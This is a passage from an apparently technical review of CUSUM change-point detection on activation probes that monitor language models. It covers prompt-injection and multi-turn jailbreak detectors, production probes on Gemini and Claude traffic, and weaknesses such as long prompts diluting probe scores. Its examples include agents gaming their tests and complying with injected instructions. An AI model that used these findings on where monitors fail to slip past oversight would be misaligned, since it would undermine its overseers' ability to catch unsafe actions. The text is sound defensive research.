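Hidden states are also available before the agent acts. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) tested whether they can predict unsafe actions on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the emails and web pages an agent reads. Among 240 attacked runs of a Qwen agent, a logistic probe on activations predicted which would end in an unsafe tool call with an AUC of 0.853, up to two steps ahead, the maximum possible in these three-step runs. However, a classifier based on word frequencies in the visible text did just as well, at 0.855. Sinha concludes that activations matter most where the text is missing or has been cleaned up.

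*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer advantage for hidden states in predicting whether an agent will eventually fail its task. In the first round of interaction, a model using simple behavioural features such as token counts and error messages was barely better than chance. Probes on hidden states in that round matched or exceeded the best result that the behavioural model reached two or three rounds later.

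Monitoring hidden states takes little computation. *The cognitive companion* (2026) describes an agent monitor that averages hidden states over the last ten tokens of each reasoning step. A linear probe on the resulting 2,560-entry vector needs 2,560 multiplications, while the model performs billions of operations per token.

### From a probe's log-odds to a CUSUM increment

CUSUM needs a log-likelihood ratio, while a probe gives a probability. Bayes' rule connects the two. Suppose that a share π of the probe's training tokens come from after a change and the rest from before it. For a token with observation *x*, the probability that it comes from after the change is

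p = π f₁(x) / [ π f₁(x) + (1 − π) f₀(x) ].

The probability that it comes from before, 1 − p, has the same denominator, which cancels when we divide one by the other:

p / (1 − p) = [ π / (1 − π) ] · [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ].

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

z(x) = ln [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ] = ln [ p / (1 − p) ] − ln [ π / (1 − π) ].

The log-likelihood ratio is the probe's log-odds minus the prior log-odds. A logistic probe's raw output *s* is its log-odds, so the increment is *s* minus a constant.

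For example, suppose 10% of the training tokens come from agents gaming their tests, and the probe gives a new token a probability of 0.3. A classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 would not flag it. But the log-odds are −0.85 and the prior log-odds are −2.20, so the increment is +1.35. The token is nearly four times as probable after the change as before it, so it raises the CUSUM statistic. The prior is the known share in the training data, so an engineer does not have to guess how often agents misbehave, as she would with Shiryaev's rule.

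The derivation requires a calibrated probe, meaning that, for example, 30% of the tokens it assigns a probability of 0.3 come from after the change. The probe does not have to extract all the information in the activation, because the algebra still holds if *x* is the probe's output instead of the whole vector. The increment is then the exact log-likelihood ratio of the score. If the scores are independent, a threshold of ln(ARL) still guarantees the ARL, so a calibrated probe that misses information lengthens the detection delay but does not weaken this guarantee.

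A constant error in the log-odds is more dangerous. In the Gaussian example with a divergence of ½ nat, if 62% of the training tokens came from after the change, forgetting to subtract the prior log-odds would add 0.49 to every increment and cancel almost all of the downward drift.

The labels also determine which change the CUSUM detects. Sinha trained one probe to distinguish unsafe runs from all others. Its AUC was 1.000 for separating attacked runs in which the agent behaved safely from runs with no attack, but only 0.672 for predicting which attacked agents would comply. It had mostly learned to recognise hostile text. The 0.853 came from training on attacked runs alone. A CUSUM that used the first kind of probe would probably stop an agent that had read a malicious email and ignored it, because the email stays in the context and could keep the score high at every later step.

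### Increments learned by a neural network

The increment can come from a neural network instead of a linear probe. *Neural network-based CUSUM for online change-point detection* (Gong, Lee and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that a network trained with logistic loss on equal numbers of observations from f₀ and f₁ would output exactly ln(f₁/f₀) if it had unlimited data and flexibility. For each *x*, the loss is f₀ ln(1 + e^φ) + f₁ ln(1 + e^−φ), where φ is the network's output, and it is smallest when e^φ = f₁/f₀.

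Their method needs no examples of the change. It keeps a window of recent observations and trains the network to distinguish them from a stored reference set collected before any change. It holds part of each window out of training, because a network can find differences between any two sets it has trained on. The increment η is the network's average output on the held-out recent observations minus its average output on held-out reference observations.

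With no change, both sets come from the same distribution, so η averages zero. Gong and colleagues therefore subtract a small positive constant D to make the drift negative:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ηₜ − D).

In one simulation with windows of 200 observations, η averaged 0.02 before the change and 1.62 after it, so D can be set comfortably between the two. Gong and colleagues also compared detectors on simulated data with 100 dimensions, at an ARL of 5,000. Their method took an average of 1,520 observations to detect a shift in the mean of a Gaussian, while a window-limited generalized likelihood ratio took 3,185. For a change in covariance, a windowed CUSUM was faster than their method, taking 921 observations against 1,218. They have no theoretical formula for the ARL and set the threshold by simulation.

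For an agent, the difficulty would be the reference set of stored activations. Activations depend on context, so a network that can use any difference between recent and stored activations will detect a change when the agent opens a new file.

*DeepLLR-CUSUM* uses a network trained to estimate the log-likelihood ratio and sets its threshold by a block bootstrap, which resamples stretches of consecutive observations to preserve short-range dependence. On hourly network traffic and synthetic data, its detection delay was 1.2 to 1.3 observations, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 for a CUSUM that assumes Gaussian data. With delays this short, nearly all the evidence comes from one observation, so the experiment barely tests how well the method accumulates weak signals. Neither of these methods, nor Itkin's learned CUSUM for false passages, used a language model's activations.

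### Why project before accumulating

In principle, CUSUM could use the whole activation vector. But for a vector of 3,584 entries, even a Gaussian model needs a covariance matrix with 6.4 million distinct entries, which the engineer would have to estimate for f₀ and perhaps again for f₁.

The problem remains if the direction of the shift is left unknown. Suppose the entries are independent with standard deviation 1, and the mean moves by 0.5 in some unknown direction. For a given starting point, the generalized likelihood ratio fits a new mean to all 3,584 entries. On unchanged data, this fit gives a statistic that averages 1,792 nats, with a standard deviation of 42. A real change adds ⅛ nat per token, so it takes about 1,000 tokens to raise the statistic by three standard deviations. If the engineer knows that the shift lies in the span of five particular directions, the standard deviation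 falls to 1.6 nats, and a rise of three standard deviations takes 38 tokens.

If the designer knows exactly which direction to monitor, a single projection loses no information about the change, because the log-likelihood ratio between two Gaussians with the same covariance is a linear function of the activation. But changes outside the chosen directions can't be detected.

### SafeDream

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas in a detector for multi-turn jailbreaks, in which a user leads a model through several innocent-looking messages until it produces something it would have refused if asked directly. The detector works on activations, with one observation per dialogue turn.

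Before the model replies, the detector takes the hidden state at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, a vector of 3,584 numbers. Yan and colleagues chose that layer because changing the activations there had the strongest effect on whether the model refused. They project the vector onto five directions associated with refusal, which an earlier study had identified, and a small attention module extracts another 64 numbers from the full vector. A two-layer network turns the resulting 69 numbers into a risk score *r* between 0 and 1. The CUSUM then adds up the log-odds of that score:

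Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + ln [ rₜ / (1 − rₜ) ] − κ),

where κ is the average log-odds in benign conversations. The detector raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold.

If G is high but still below the threshold, SafeDream simulates how the conversation might continue. A small Transformer with 1.2 million parameters predicts the next 69 numbers from the conversation so far and a possible next user message. The system generates sixteen three-turn continuations, eight with messages drawn at random from known attacks and eight with messages from benign dialogues, and continues the CUSUM through each. If G ends much higher on average in the attack continuations, the conversation looks vulnerable and the system raises the alarm early. These simulations add less than a tenth of a second.

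Yan and colleagues tested SafeDream on three benchmarks: XGuard-Train (about 30,000 attacks, averaging around five turns), SafeDialBench (4,000 conversations in two languages, with seven attack strategies) and SafeMTData (1,700 conversations of about 8.7 turns). For each attack, GPT-4o wrote a harmless dialogue on the same topic and of similar length, so that a detector could not succeed by recognising topics. Three separate classifiers labelled every response, and the model counted as having complied at the first response that at least two of them labelled harmful. The lead is the number of turns from the alarm to that response, and is negative if the alarm comes later.

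Five of the eight baselines are guardrails, separate models that judge each turn in isolation from the others. The other three retrain the language model to resist attacks. For these, Yan and colleagues counted a refusal as an alarm. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then the lead, measured in turns.

| Method | Type | XGuard-Train | SafeDialBench | SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDream | CUSUM on activations | 7.9%, 1.11 | 6.6%, 1.20 | 8.0%, 1.06 |
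| TARS | retrained model | 5.9%, 0.38 | 5.7%, 0.55 | 4.2%, 0.31 |
| X-Boundary | retrained model | 7.0%, 0.33 | 9.4%, 0.37 | 9.1%, 0.28 |
| Circuit Breaker | retrained model | 9.4%, 0.25 | 7.1%, 0.42 | 8.4%, 0.23 |
| SelfDefend | guardrail | 22.0%, −0.07 | 11.5%, −0.18 | 23.8%, −0.35 |
| GuardReasoner | guardrail | 14.7%, −0.18 | 13.7%, −0.23 | 13.9%, −0.39 |
| BingoGuard | guardrail | 17.6%, −0.45 | 13.2%, −0.55 | 17.8%, −0.36 |
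| R2-Guard | guardrail | 18.8%, −0.59 | 16.9%, −0.64 | 13.7%, −0.41 |
| WildGuard | guardrail | 22.4%, −0.53 | 17.7%, −0.89 | 19.4%, −0.68 |

SafeDream gives the earliest warning on all three benchmarks and beats all five guardrails on both measures. The comparison with TARS is less clear, because TARS has fewer false positives on each benchmark and Yan and colleagues did not compare leads at equal false-positive rates. The lead also depends on what counts as compliance. If a flag from one classifier is enough, SafeDream's alarm on XGuard-Train comes an average of 1.53 turns after the first harmful response, which is still earlier than TARS's at 2.28 turns.

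### What the CUSUM contributes

Yan and colleagues repeated the XGuard-Train experiment with one component removed at a time. Removing CUSUM raised the false-positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%, but it also raised the lead from 1.11 turns to 1.49 and the share of attacks detected from 88.7% to 93.8%. CUSUM therefore makes alarms rarer and later in this system, but a stricter threshold on the version without CUSUM would do the same. Because the ablation does not compare the two versions at the same false-positive rate, it cannot show that accumulating evidence gives a better trade-off than using a stricter threshold on each turn.

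Other components mattered more for early warning. Without the simulated futures, the lead fell to 0.53 turns and the detection rate fell to 75.4%. Without the five refusal directions, the lead was 0.33 turns and the false-positive rate was 15.5%, which supports projecting onto known directions first. Using fewer than five directions also gave worse results.

The training labels may explain why CUSUM improves the lead so little. The risk network learns mainly to predict what share of the three classifiers will call the coming response harmful. In the early turns of an attack, the responses are still harmless, so the label is zero, as it is for a benign dialogue. By the derivation above, the log-odds then measure evidence that the model is about to comply, which would not build up over the early turns as evidence of an attack would. The simulated futures partly offset this, because the network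 also trains on simulated attack states labelled as risky.

Another of the experiments raises a problem for CUSUM. A classifier that processed each turn separately distinguished attacks from benign dialogues with an AUC of 0.517, close to guessing. The Transformer reached 0.908, but this fell to 0.633 when Yan and colleagues shuffled the turns. They conclude that the signal is in the order of the turns. CUSUM, however, adds up scores for single turns, and five scores that weak would provide almost no evidence of an attack.

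### The missing downward drift

The constant κ creates a problem for longer conversations. CUSUM relies on a negative drift before the change, but SafeDream subtracts κ, the average benign log-odds, so its increments average zero in benign dialogue. Without downward drift, G is a random walk that cannot go below zero, so it tends to rise, contrary to Yan and colleagues' claim that it stays near zero. If the increments are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and no alarm stops the process, G averages 1.9σ after nine turns, 7.4σ after 100 and about 25σ after 1,000.

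The paper's appendix leaves unclear whether the running system has this flaw. It lists κ as a "tolerance", which could mean an allowance set above the benign average, but gives no value for κ or the alarm threshold. The main text and the appendix's formula for simulated futures both subtract the same κ, so the published design appears to have zero drift.

In a short dialogue this does little harm, because the conversation ends before G has moved far from zero, and G resets for the next one. On SafeMTData, where dialogues last about nine turns, the false-positive rate was 8.0%. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, a zero-drift CUSUM would produce that rate with a threshold of about 5σ, but its ARL would be only 38 turns. If the same detector checked an agent once per step, it would raise a false alarm in about two thirds of harmless 42-step runs and 95% of harmless 100-step runs.

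Raising the threshold lengthens the ARL only slowly, because without negative drift the ARL grows with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially. An ARL of 10,000 observations would require a threshold of about 99σ. If the mean log-odds then rose by σ at the change, the alarm would take about 100 observations. A CUSUM with its reference value halfway between the two means has the same ARL with a delay of 15 observations.

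Real conversations could be worse than this calculation suggests. Since κ is an average over many benign dialogues, a harmless conversation about, say, poisons may stay above it throughout. The drift is then positive, and G climbs steadily towards the threshold.

Kataria, Sequeira and Yardi (2026), in *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching*, found a simple fix for the same problem in radio receivers. Their convenient approximation to the log-likelihood ratio averages zero before the change, so they subtract the midpoint between its means before and after the change. SafeDream could do the same, since Yan and colleagues have labelled attacks from which to estimate the mean after the change.

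A setting that causes false alarms over a long run can go unnoticed in short tests, or even improve the results. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) runs a CUSUM on token entropies, which measure the model's uncertainty about each next token, to find hostile text inside single prompts. It standardises the entropies against a baseline and subtracts nothing further. Adding 0.5 to every increment improved the balance of precision and recall on all six models tested, even though it pushes the statistic upwards on ordinary text. This works because each prompt is short, but a detector with the same setting would be certain to raise a false alarm over 200,000 tokens.

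### Evidence from long agent runs

No published study appears to have run CUSUM, or any similar detector, on activations over long agent runs and reported the detector's average run length (ARL). SafeDream uses the closest method, but it works on dialogues of five to nine turns and reports false alarms per conversation.

Ruan and colleagues worked in the most similar setting. They ran three small models through a text-based crafting game, with up to 20 rounds per episode, and a simulated shopping site, with up to 10. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe read the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action and stopped the episode if the predicted chance of failure was too high. They chose the six thresholds together so that a target share of the episodes that would have succeeded, such as 90%, would pass all six checks. With a 90% target, the system saved up to 60% of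 generated tokens, and the share that passed stayed close to the target in all 24 configurations.

This method monitors an agent's activations sequentially and controls the rate of false alarms per episode. However, each check uses only the current round's score, so weak evidence does not accumulate across rounds. The probes also predict how an episode will end, often from the first round, in which case there is no change point to find. The checks stop after round six, so an agent that went wrong in round 15 would trigger no alarm.

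## The case for a better score with simple smoothing

Google and Anthropic have both described activation probes that run on live traffic. They train the strongest probe they can, smooth its output over a handful of tokens, and act when the smoothed score passes one fixed threshold, rather than feeding the scores into a CUSUM. In Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a probe that needs little compute screens all of Claude's traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that Google's design for Gemini follows the same outline. Neither company argues against accumulating evidence, but there is a good argument for their simpler approach.

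### How much smoothing a score needs

The 200,000-token coding run again serves as the example, with independent Gaussian scores and one false alarm per 1.9 million tokens. If a probe separated altered tokens from normal ones by five standard deviations, a threshold on single tokens would raise the alarm about two tokens after the change. CUSUM would raise it less than one token sooner, because no detector can react before the first altered token arrives.

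Real probes are much weaker. The best of Silva and colleagues' probes reached an AUC of 0.83, which corresponds to a separation of about 1.35 standard deviations. At that separation, a threshold on single tokens takes nearly 5,000 tokens to raise the alarm. Averaging the scores of the last 16 tokens cuts the standard deviation to a quarter of a single score's, so the alarm limit drops from 4.88 to 1.22, and the expected average passes it after 15 altered tokens. A CUSUM designed for the same shift also takes about 15 tokens.

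More generally, suppose the change raises the score by δ standard deviations and the limit sits *c* standard deviations above the baseline. An average over M tokens will usually end up above its limit only if

M > (c/δ)².

Doubling the separation therefore cuts the necessary window to a quarter. This is the main reason to work on the probe before the detector. But light smoothing fails when the shift is too small. For the shift of 0.5 in the original coding example, the window needs at least 96 tokens. With a 16-token window, the expected average never reaches the limit, so detection depends on a chance run of high scores.

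### Smoothing rules as control charts

Let sₜ be the probe's score at token *t*. The sliding-window mean is

aₜ = (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋M₊₁) / M.

This is Shewhart's chart on averages with overlapping groups, so the detector does not have to wait for a group to finish, but it must store the last M scores.

The exponential moving average (EMA) is the geometric moving average of the factory charts, applied to the probe's score. It needs to store only one number:

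Eₜ = λsₜ + (1 − λ)Eₜ₋₁, E₀ = 0.

For independent scores, the EMA ends up with the same variance as a window of M tokens when λ = 2/(M + 1), so λ = 0.118 corresponds to 16 tokens. Kramár and colleagues trace the EMA's use in probes to *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, and adopt the same setting of λ = 0.5. This smooths very lightly, equivalent to a window of three tokens.

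An EMA discards old evidence at a fixed rate. At λ = 0.118, a score from 50 tokens ago has about 1/500 of the weight of the newest one. CUSUM gives equal weight to every score since it last returned to zero, so it can add up a faint signal over thousands of tokens.

Both averages produce a stream, but a classifier has to give one verdict on a whole prompt. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several ways to get from one to the other, including the mean over all tokens, the last token's score, the highest score, and the maximum of rolling means:

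R = max over t of aₜ.

The maximum of rolling means, R, exceeds a threshold exactly when the sliding-window mean has exceeded it at some token. R is therefore a control chart read after the text has ended, and a monitor could instead check the mean at each token and stop at the first crossing. Likewise, the maximum of the unsmoothed scores corresponds to Shewhart's chart on single observations, and the maximum of an exponential moving average (EMA) corresponds to the geometric moving average chart.

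Kramár and colleagues' own rule, MultiMax, departs further from the charts. A small neural network first transforms each token's activation into a vector yⱼ. The probe then has H heads, each with a learned direction v, and adds up the highest score that each head has given to any token:

F = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ).

The heads can peak at different tokens, so one head's peak at token 1,000 and another's at token 150,000 both count in full towards the same total, even if they are unrelated. The total also never falls as the text grows, whereas a CUSUM drifts back to zero.

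### Why a maximum rises with the length of the text

The maximum of *n* random scores tends to increase with *n*. For independent Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the maximum averages 2.5 over 100 tokens, 3.9 over 10,000 and 4.9 over a million. It grows roughly as √(2 ln n), without limit, even though the distribution of the scores stays the same.

Averaging over a window of 10 tokens shrinks the noise, so its maximum over a million tokens falls from 4.9 to about 1.5. This makes a lasting shift of one or two standard deviations much easier to see. The maximum of the averages still grows slowly as more tokens arrive.

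A threshold is therefore only right for texts of about the length on which the engineer set it. If 1% of harmless 1,000-token texts exceed it, and each stretch of 1,000 tokens is independent, then 87% of harmless 200,000-token runs will exceed it. CUSUM has the same problem, because the maximum of its statistic also rises with length. But CUSUM's users set the threshold by an average run length in observations, from which they can work out the false-alarm rate for a run of any length.

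Adding up several maxima makes the score depend even more on text length. With ten independent Gaussian heads, the MultiMax total would rise by about 16 between 1,000 and a million tokens, while its standard deviation at 1,000 tokens is about 1.1. Almost every harmless long text would then exceed a threshold set on short texts.

### Gemini's probes on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from real activations in one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts only and chose every threshold on short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

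For the long tests, they padded ordinary coding requests with whole software repositories, to an average length of more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks the same way, but put a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. These texts are several times longer than the example coding run. The table gives the share of harmless prompts flagged and the share of attacks missed. The attention probes it lists are described below.

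| Classifier | Short traffic flagged | Long traffic flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, maximum of EMA | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, maximum of rolling means | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
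| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The mean misses almost every long attack. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so even an extreme score on those tokens barely changes the mean.

An attention probe should do better because it learns which tokens to weight more heavily in its average, but harmful tokens need a larger weight advantage in longer prompts. Each token's weight is proportional to exp(q·yⱼ), where *q* is a learned direction. For 100 harmful tokens to make up half the total weight among 900,000 others, each must have about 9,000 times the weight of a harmless token, which requires a gap of 9.1 in q·yⱼ. In a 1,000-token prompt, a gap of 2.2 is enough, so training on short prompts is unlikely to produce the larger gap. In Kramár and colleagues' results,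 the attention probe flags no harmless long prompts and misses 88% of the attacks, although they describe its fault on long prompts as flagging too much.

Taking a maximum prevents the dilution but raises the false alarm rate on long prompts. The EMA probe's miss rate falls to 1.7%, but it flags long harmless prompts 13 times as often as short ones. If false alarms were independent, a long prompt equivalent to about 14 short ones would produce this rate. MultiMax has the same weakness, and its 20-head version flags 82% of long harmless prompts, as expected when the total includes more maxima. Length may not explain the entire rise, because the repositories may also contain code that triggers a probe.

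The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments combines the two ideas. It takes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and then the maximum over all windows:

vₜ = Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ), summing over the last 10 tokens.

A harmful token now shares weight with at most nine others, however long the prompt is, and a single odd token can cause a false alarm only if it outweighs its neighbours. This probe misses 3% of long attacks and flags 1.2% of harmless long prompts, less than twice its rate on harmless short ones. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts works about as well, but its training cost 22 times as much.

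Two designs from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, ended up resembling MultiMax. The better one missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues also found that choosing the best of 100 random starting points for training typically lowered the overall error by 0.003, while going from the mean-pooled linear probe to the best design lowered it by 0.039. These results suggest that improving the form of the score, including how it combines tokens, helps more than trying many starting points.

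Even with smoothing, the probe makes many errors on some kinds of conversation. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns. The EMA probe missed only 5% of them, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. When Kramár and colleagues sent uncertain cases, 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error rate was lower than with either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide.

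Kramár and colleagues did not study whether a probe could flag a model's own output partway through a run. A harmful request buried in a repository raises the score for only a few dozen tokens, so a short window is close to the best choice for detecting it. The coding agent, however, spends 70,000 tokens rewriting its tests, and a 10-token window may discard most of the evidence of such a lasting change.

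### A streaming probe on Claude's traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a linear probe that scores the model's output as it appears. The probe takes the activations of all of Claude's layers as input and is trained to recognise help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. During training, it averages the log-odds over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that a single odd token cannot cause a whole exchange to be flagged. In use, it switches to an exponential moving average (EMA), because this does not need a buffer of past scores.

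Such a probe is difficult to train because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless words and later diverge, one into weapons advice and the other into ordinary chemistry. If half the exchanges with this opening turn out harmful, an ordinary loss pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the harmless opening. A change detector would then start from an already high baseline.

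To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues weight the loss at each token by

exp(aₜ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(aᵤ/τ),

where aₜ is the smoothed log-odds, the sum runs over the exchange, and τ is 1. A token with log-odds of −3 gets about one four-hundredth of the weight of a token with log-odds of +3. The probe can call the opening harmless at almost no cost, provided that it scores the harmful part highly later. In a harmless exchange, any confident accusation gets a large weight and a large penalty. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe in tests on recorded jailbreaks, and the two together worked best.

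This produces the low-then-high pattern that a change detector needs, without requiring labeled change points. But the weighting breaks the link between log-odds and likelihood ratios that CUSUM relies on. The probe's output is no longer a calibrated estimate for each token, so subtracting the prior log-odds does not turn it into a proper CUSUM increment, and a threshold of ln(ARL) no longer guarantees the target average run length.

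Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, in a shadow deployment that scored the traffic without intervening. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The probe therefore flagged roughly 110 exchanges for every one that the full system would have refused, so the 0.05% figure is not the probe's own false-alarm rate. Such a loose threshold works because a flag only sends the exchange to the second classifier, but it would be unusable if each flag halted an agent.

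Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These tools are more elaborate than the linear probe with a threshold described above, so this judgement does not directly apply to it. Lindsey writes that Anthropic wants such monitors because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes their visible reasoning a poorer guide to what they are doing.

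### Measuring delay on false passages

None of these figures shows how quickly a probe reacts, or whether a CUSUM would react sooner. Itkin compared the two approaches directly, using 33 numbers per token instead of activations. These numbers include text features, output probabilities and a check on whether one text supports another. The data came from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which human annotators marked the false passages. The test set has 2,700 answers averaging about 126 tokens, and 943 of them contain at least one false passage.

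Itkin first checked that the problem resembles change-point detection. The next token is false 0.44% of the time after a true token and 91% of the time after a false one. False passages are therefore rare and tend to continue once they start, although they last only 11 tokens on average.

The detectors differ in whether they use a better score, accumulation or both. A logistic regression and a more flexible model made of decision trees each score one token at a time and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A small recurrent network carries information forward from token to token. Itkin tested the network with a plain threshold and with an explicit CUSUM applied to its log-odds. The CUSUM's reference value is halfway between the average log-odds of true and false tokens.

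To compare the detectors fairly, Itkin joined all the clean answers into one long stream, ran each detector on it, resetting after every alarm, and adjusted the thresholds until every detector had the same ARL. Each cell below gives the detector's average delay in tokens on the false passages it caught, followed by the share of false passages it caught.

| Detector | ARL 50 | ARL 100 | ARL 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
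| Logistic regression, threshold | 30.7 (35%) | 30.8 (31%) | 35.9 (20%) |
| Decision trees, threshold | 14.4 (38%) | 17.9 (40%) | 21.4 (33%) |
| Recurrent network, threshold | 11.2 (26%) | 13.4 (30%) | 14.0 (27%) |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM | 9.0 (19%) | 11.5 (24%) | 13.3 (32%) |
| Lorden's floor | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

At an ARL of 100, the full system cuts the delay from 30.8 tokens to 11.5. Itkin splits this reduction of 19.3 tokens into three steps. Replacing logistic regression with decision trees cuts 12.9 tokens (95% confidence interval 8.8 to 17.0). Feeding the trees' score into a CUSUM cuts another 4.5 (1.8 to 7.1). Using the recurrent network, which can take earlier tokens into account, cuts the last 1.9, but this difference is within the noise. About two thirds of the reduction comes from scoring each token better, and about a quarter comes from accumulating the scores.

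The order of the steps hardly affects this split, because a CUSUM also saves about 4.5 tokens when run on the logistic regression. Across five full retrainings from random starting points, accumulation saved an average of 3.4 tokens (standard deviation 0.7).

Accumulating a bad score can be worse than putting a threshold on a decent one. Itkin fitted Gaussian distributions to the 33 features before and after the change, ignoring correlations between features, and used the resulting log-likelihood ratio as the CUSUM increment. This detector took about 41 tokens to detect the change, longer than logistic regression with no accumulation. The features are far from Gaussian, and adding more of them made the result worse.

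### Counting the misses

The delays in the table exclude the passages that each detector missed, which are the majority. At an ARL of 100, the detectors caught about 30% of passages overall, ranging from 24% for the CUSUM to 40% for the decision trees. A detector that catches only the most obvious passages can look fast because the harder ones it misses are left out of its average delay.

Itkin's second measure counts each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the answer. The average delay under this measure is 56 to 66 tokens, so a reader would typically see text several times as long as an average false passage before any warning.

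The second measure also makes the advantage of accumulation less certain, because Itkin's three-step split uses only the passages that each detector caught. Suppose every miss counts as a delay of 70 tokens, which reproduces the CUSUM's overall average of 56. The decision trees, which raise alarms more slowly but miss fewer passages, would then have a shorter average delay of about 49 tokens. (Itkin elsewhere gives the CUSUM's recall as 31%, which would narrow the gap to about three tokens.) At an ARL of 200, the two detectors caught nearly equal shares of the passages. The CUSUM's delay among caught passages was 13.3 tokens, against 21.4 for the decision trees, and the same assumption gives closer overall averages of 52 and 54.

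An alarm before the false passage begins also counts as a miss, which probably explains why the CUSUM catches more passages as its threshold gets stricter, from 19% at an ARL of 50 to 32% at an ARL of 200. Itkin describes an ARL of 100 as a tight limit on false alarms, but it means a false alarm in about 70% of clean 126-token answers. Over a 200,000-token agent run, it would mean about 2,000 false alarms. Stricter limits would require more evidence from passages that last only 11 tokens on average.

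### Where the information goes

The recurrent network's score delivers only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats that the features carry per token. Itkin attributes nearly all of this loss to compressing 33 features into a single number, which reduces the information by a factor of about 4. Running a CUSUM on that number reduces it by a further factor of only 1.1. The CUSUM is therefore close to the best possible accumulation rule for this score, and tuning the detector can gain perhaps 10%.

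The estimate of 3.5 nats assumes Gaussian features, but the failed CUSUM showed that the Gaussian assumption fits poorly. A method based on distances between neighbouring data points gives 2.8 nats. On either estimate, the score captures between a fifth and a third of the available information. Both estimates, and the floor of 1.3 tokens, wrongly treat successive tokens as independent.

Much of the lost information is hard for a running sum of one score to use, because false passages change the spread of the features more than their averages. The difference in averages accounts for only 0.40 nats in the raw features, and the recurrent network raises this to 1.5 in its internal state. Itkin also tried a CUSUM on the change in spread and correlation. It detected 6.5 percentage points more passages than the decision trees at the same ARL, with similar delays, but only in answers from open-weight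 models.

Training the network with an added penalty for noisy scores on true tokens did not recover the loss. Itkin found that the noise fell, but the separation between true and false tokens fell in proportion. The delay with misses counted went from 55.4 tokens to 54.9, within the variation between training runs. Itkin suggests looking instead for features whose averages differ more sharply between true and false passages, and mentions probes of internal states as one source. This is a reason to expect better results from activations, but the experiment did not test them.

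### The reply from the side of accumulation

Supporters of CUSUM can accept most of this argument. CUSUM saved 4.5 tokens, a statistically significant improvement, and it requires only one addition per token and no retraining of the trees. A designer can also combine a better score with accumulation, as the fastest detector in the experiment did.

False passages are also an unfavourable test of accumulation, because they have only 11 altered tokens on average. With so little evidence to add up, the quality of each score matters most. In the coding example, the shift is faint but lasts 70,000 tokens, and accumulation turns a probable miss into a quick alarm, at least if the tokens are independent. Itkin's split between score and accumulation could be very different for such long, faint changes, but nobody has measured it on activations.

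The strongest part of the reply concerns measurement, because Itkin could divide the gain into its parts only by defining a change point, matching the detectors' ARLs and counting the tokens until the alarm. Kramár and colleagues instead report errors per prompt. In their tests on recorded jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point while the model was writing, so a flag on the last token of a weapons recipe scored the same as a flag on the first.

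## The case for tests that need no known distributions

A threshold of ln(ARL) guarantees a CUSUM's false-alarm rate only if its increments are true log-likelihood ratios. A fixed threshold on a smoothed score keeps its false-alarm rate only on text similar to the text used to set it. A third group of researchers aims to keep the guarantee without needing known distributions. They assume only one weak property of normal runs, such as an upper limit on the average score, and build a detector whose false-alarm guarantee holds for every stream with that property. Xie considers this kind of inference a natural fit for language models because users prompt them repeatedly and choose which outputs to act on, behaviors that ordinary tests do not account for.

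### Betting against a normal run

The standard construction is a game. A gambler starts with wealth 1. Before each score X arrives, she chooses a payoff function b, and the score then multiplies her wealth by b(X):

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ · bₜ(Xₜ), M₀ = 1.

The payoff can never be negative, and its average given all earlier scores must be at most 1 under the null hypothesis that the run is normal. The bettor's expected wealth therefore cannot grow during a normal run, however she bets. If her wealth still grows large, either she was lucky or the null hypothesis is false.

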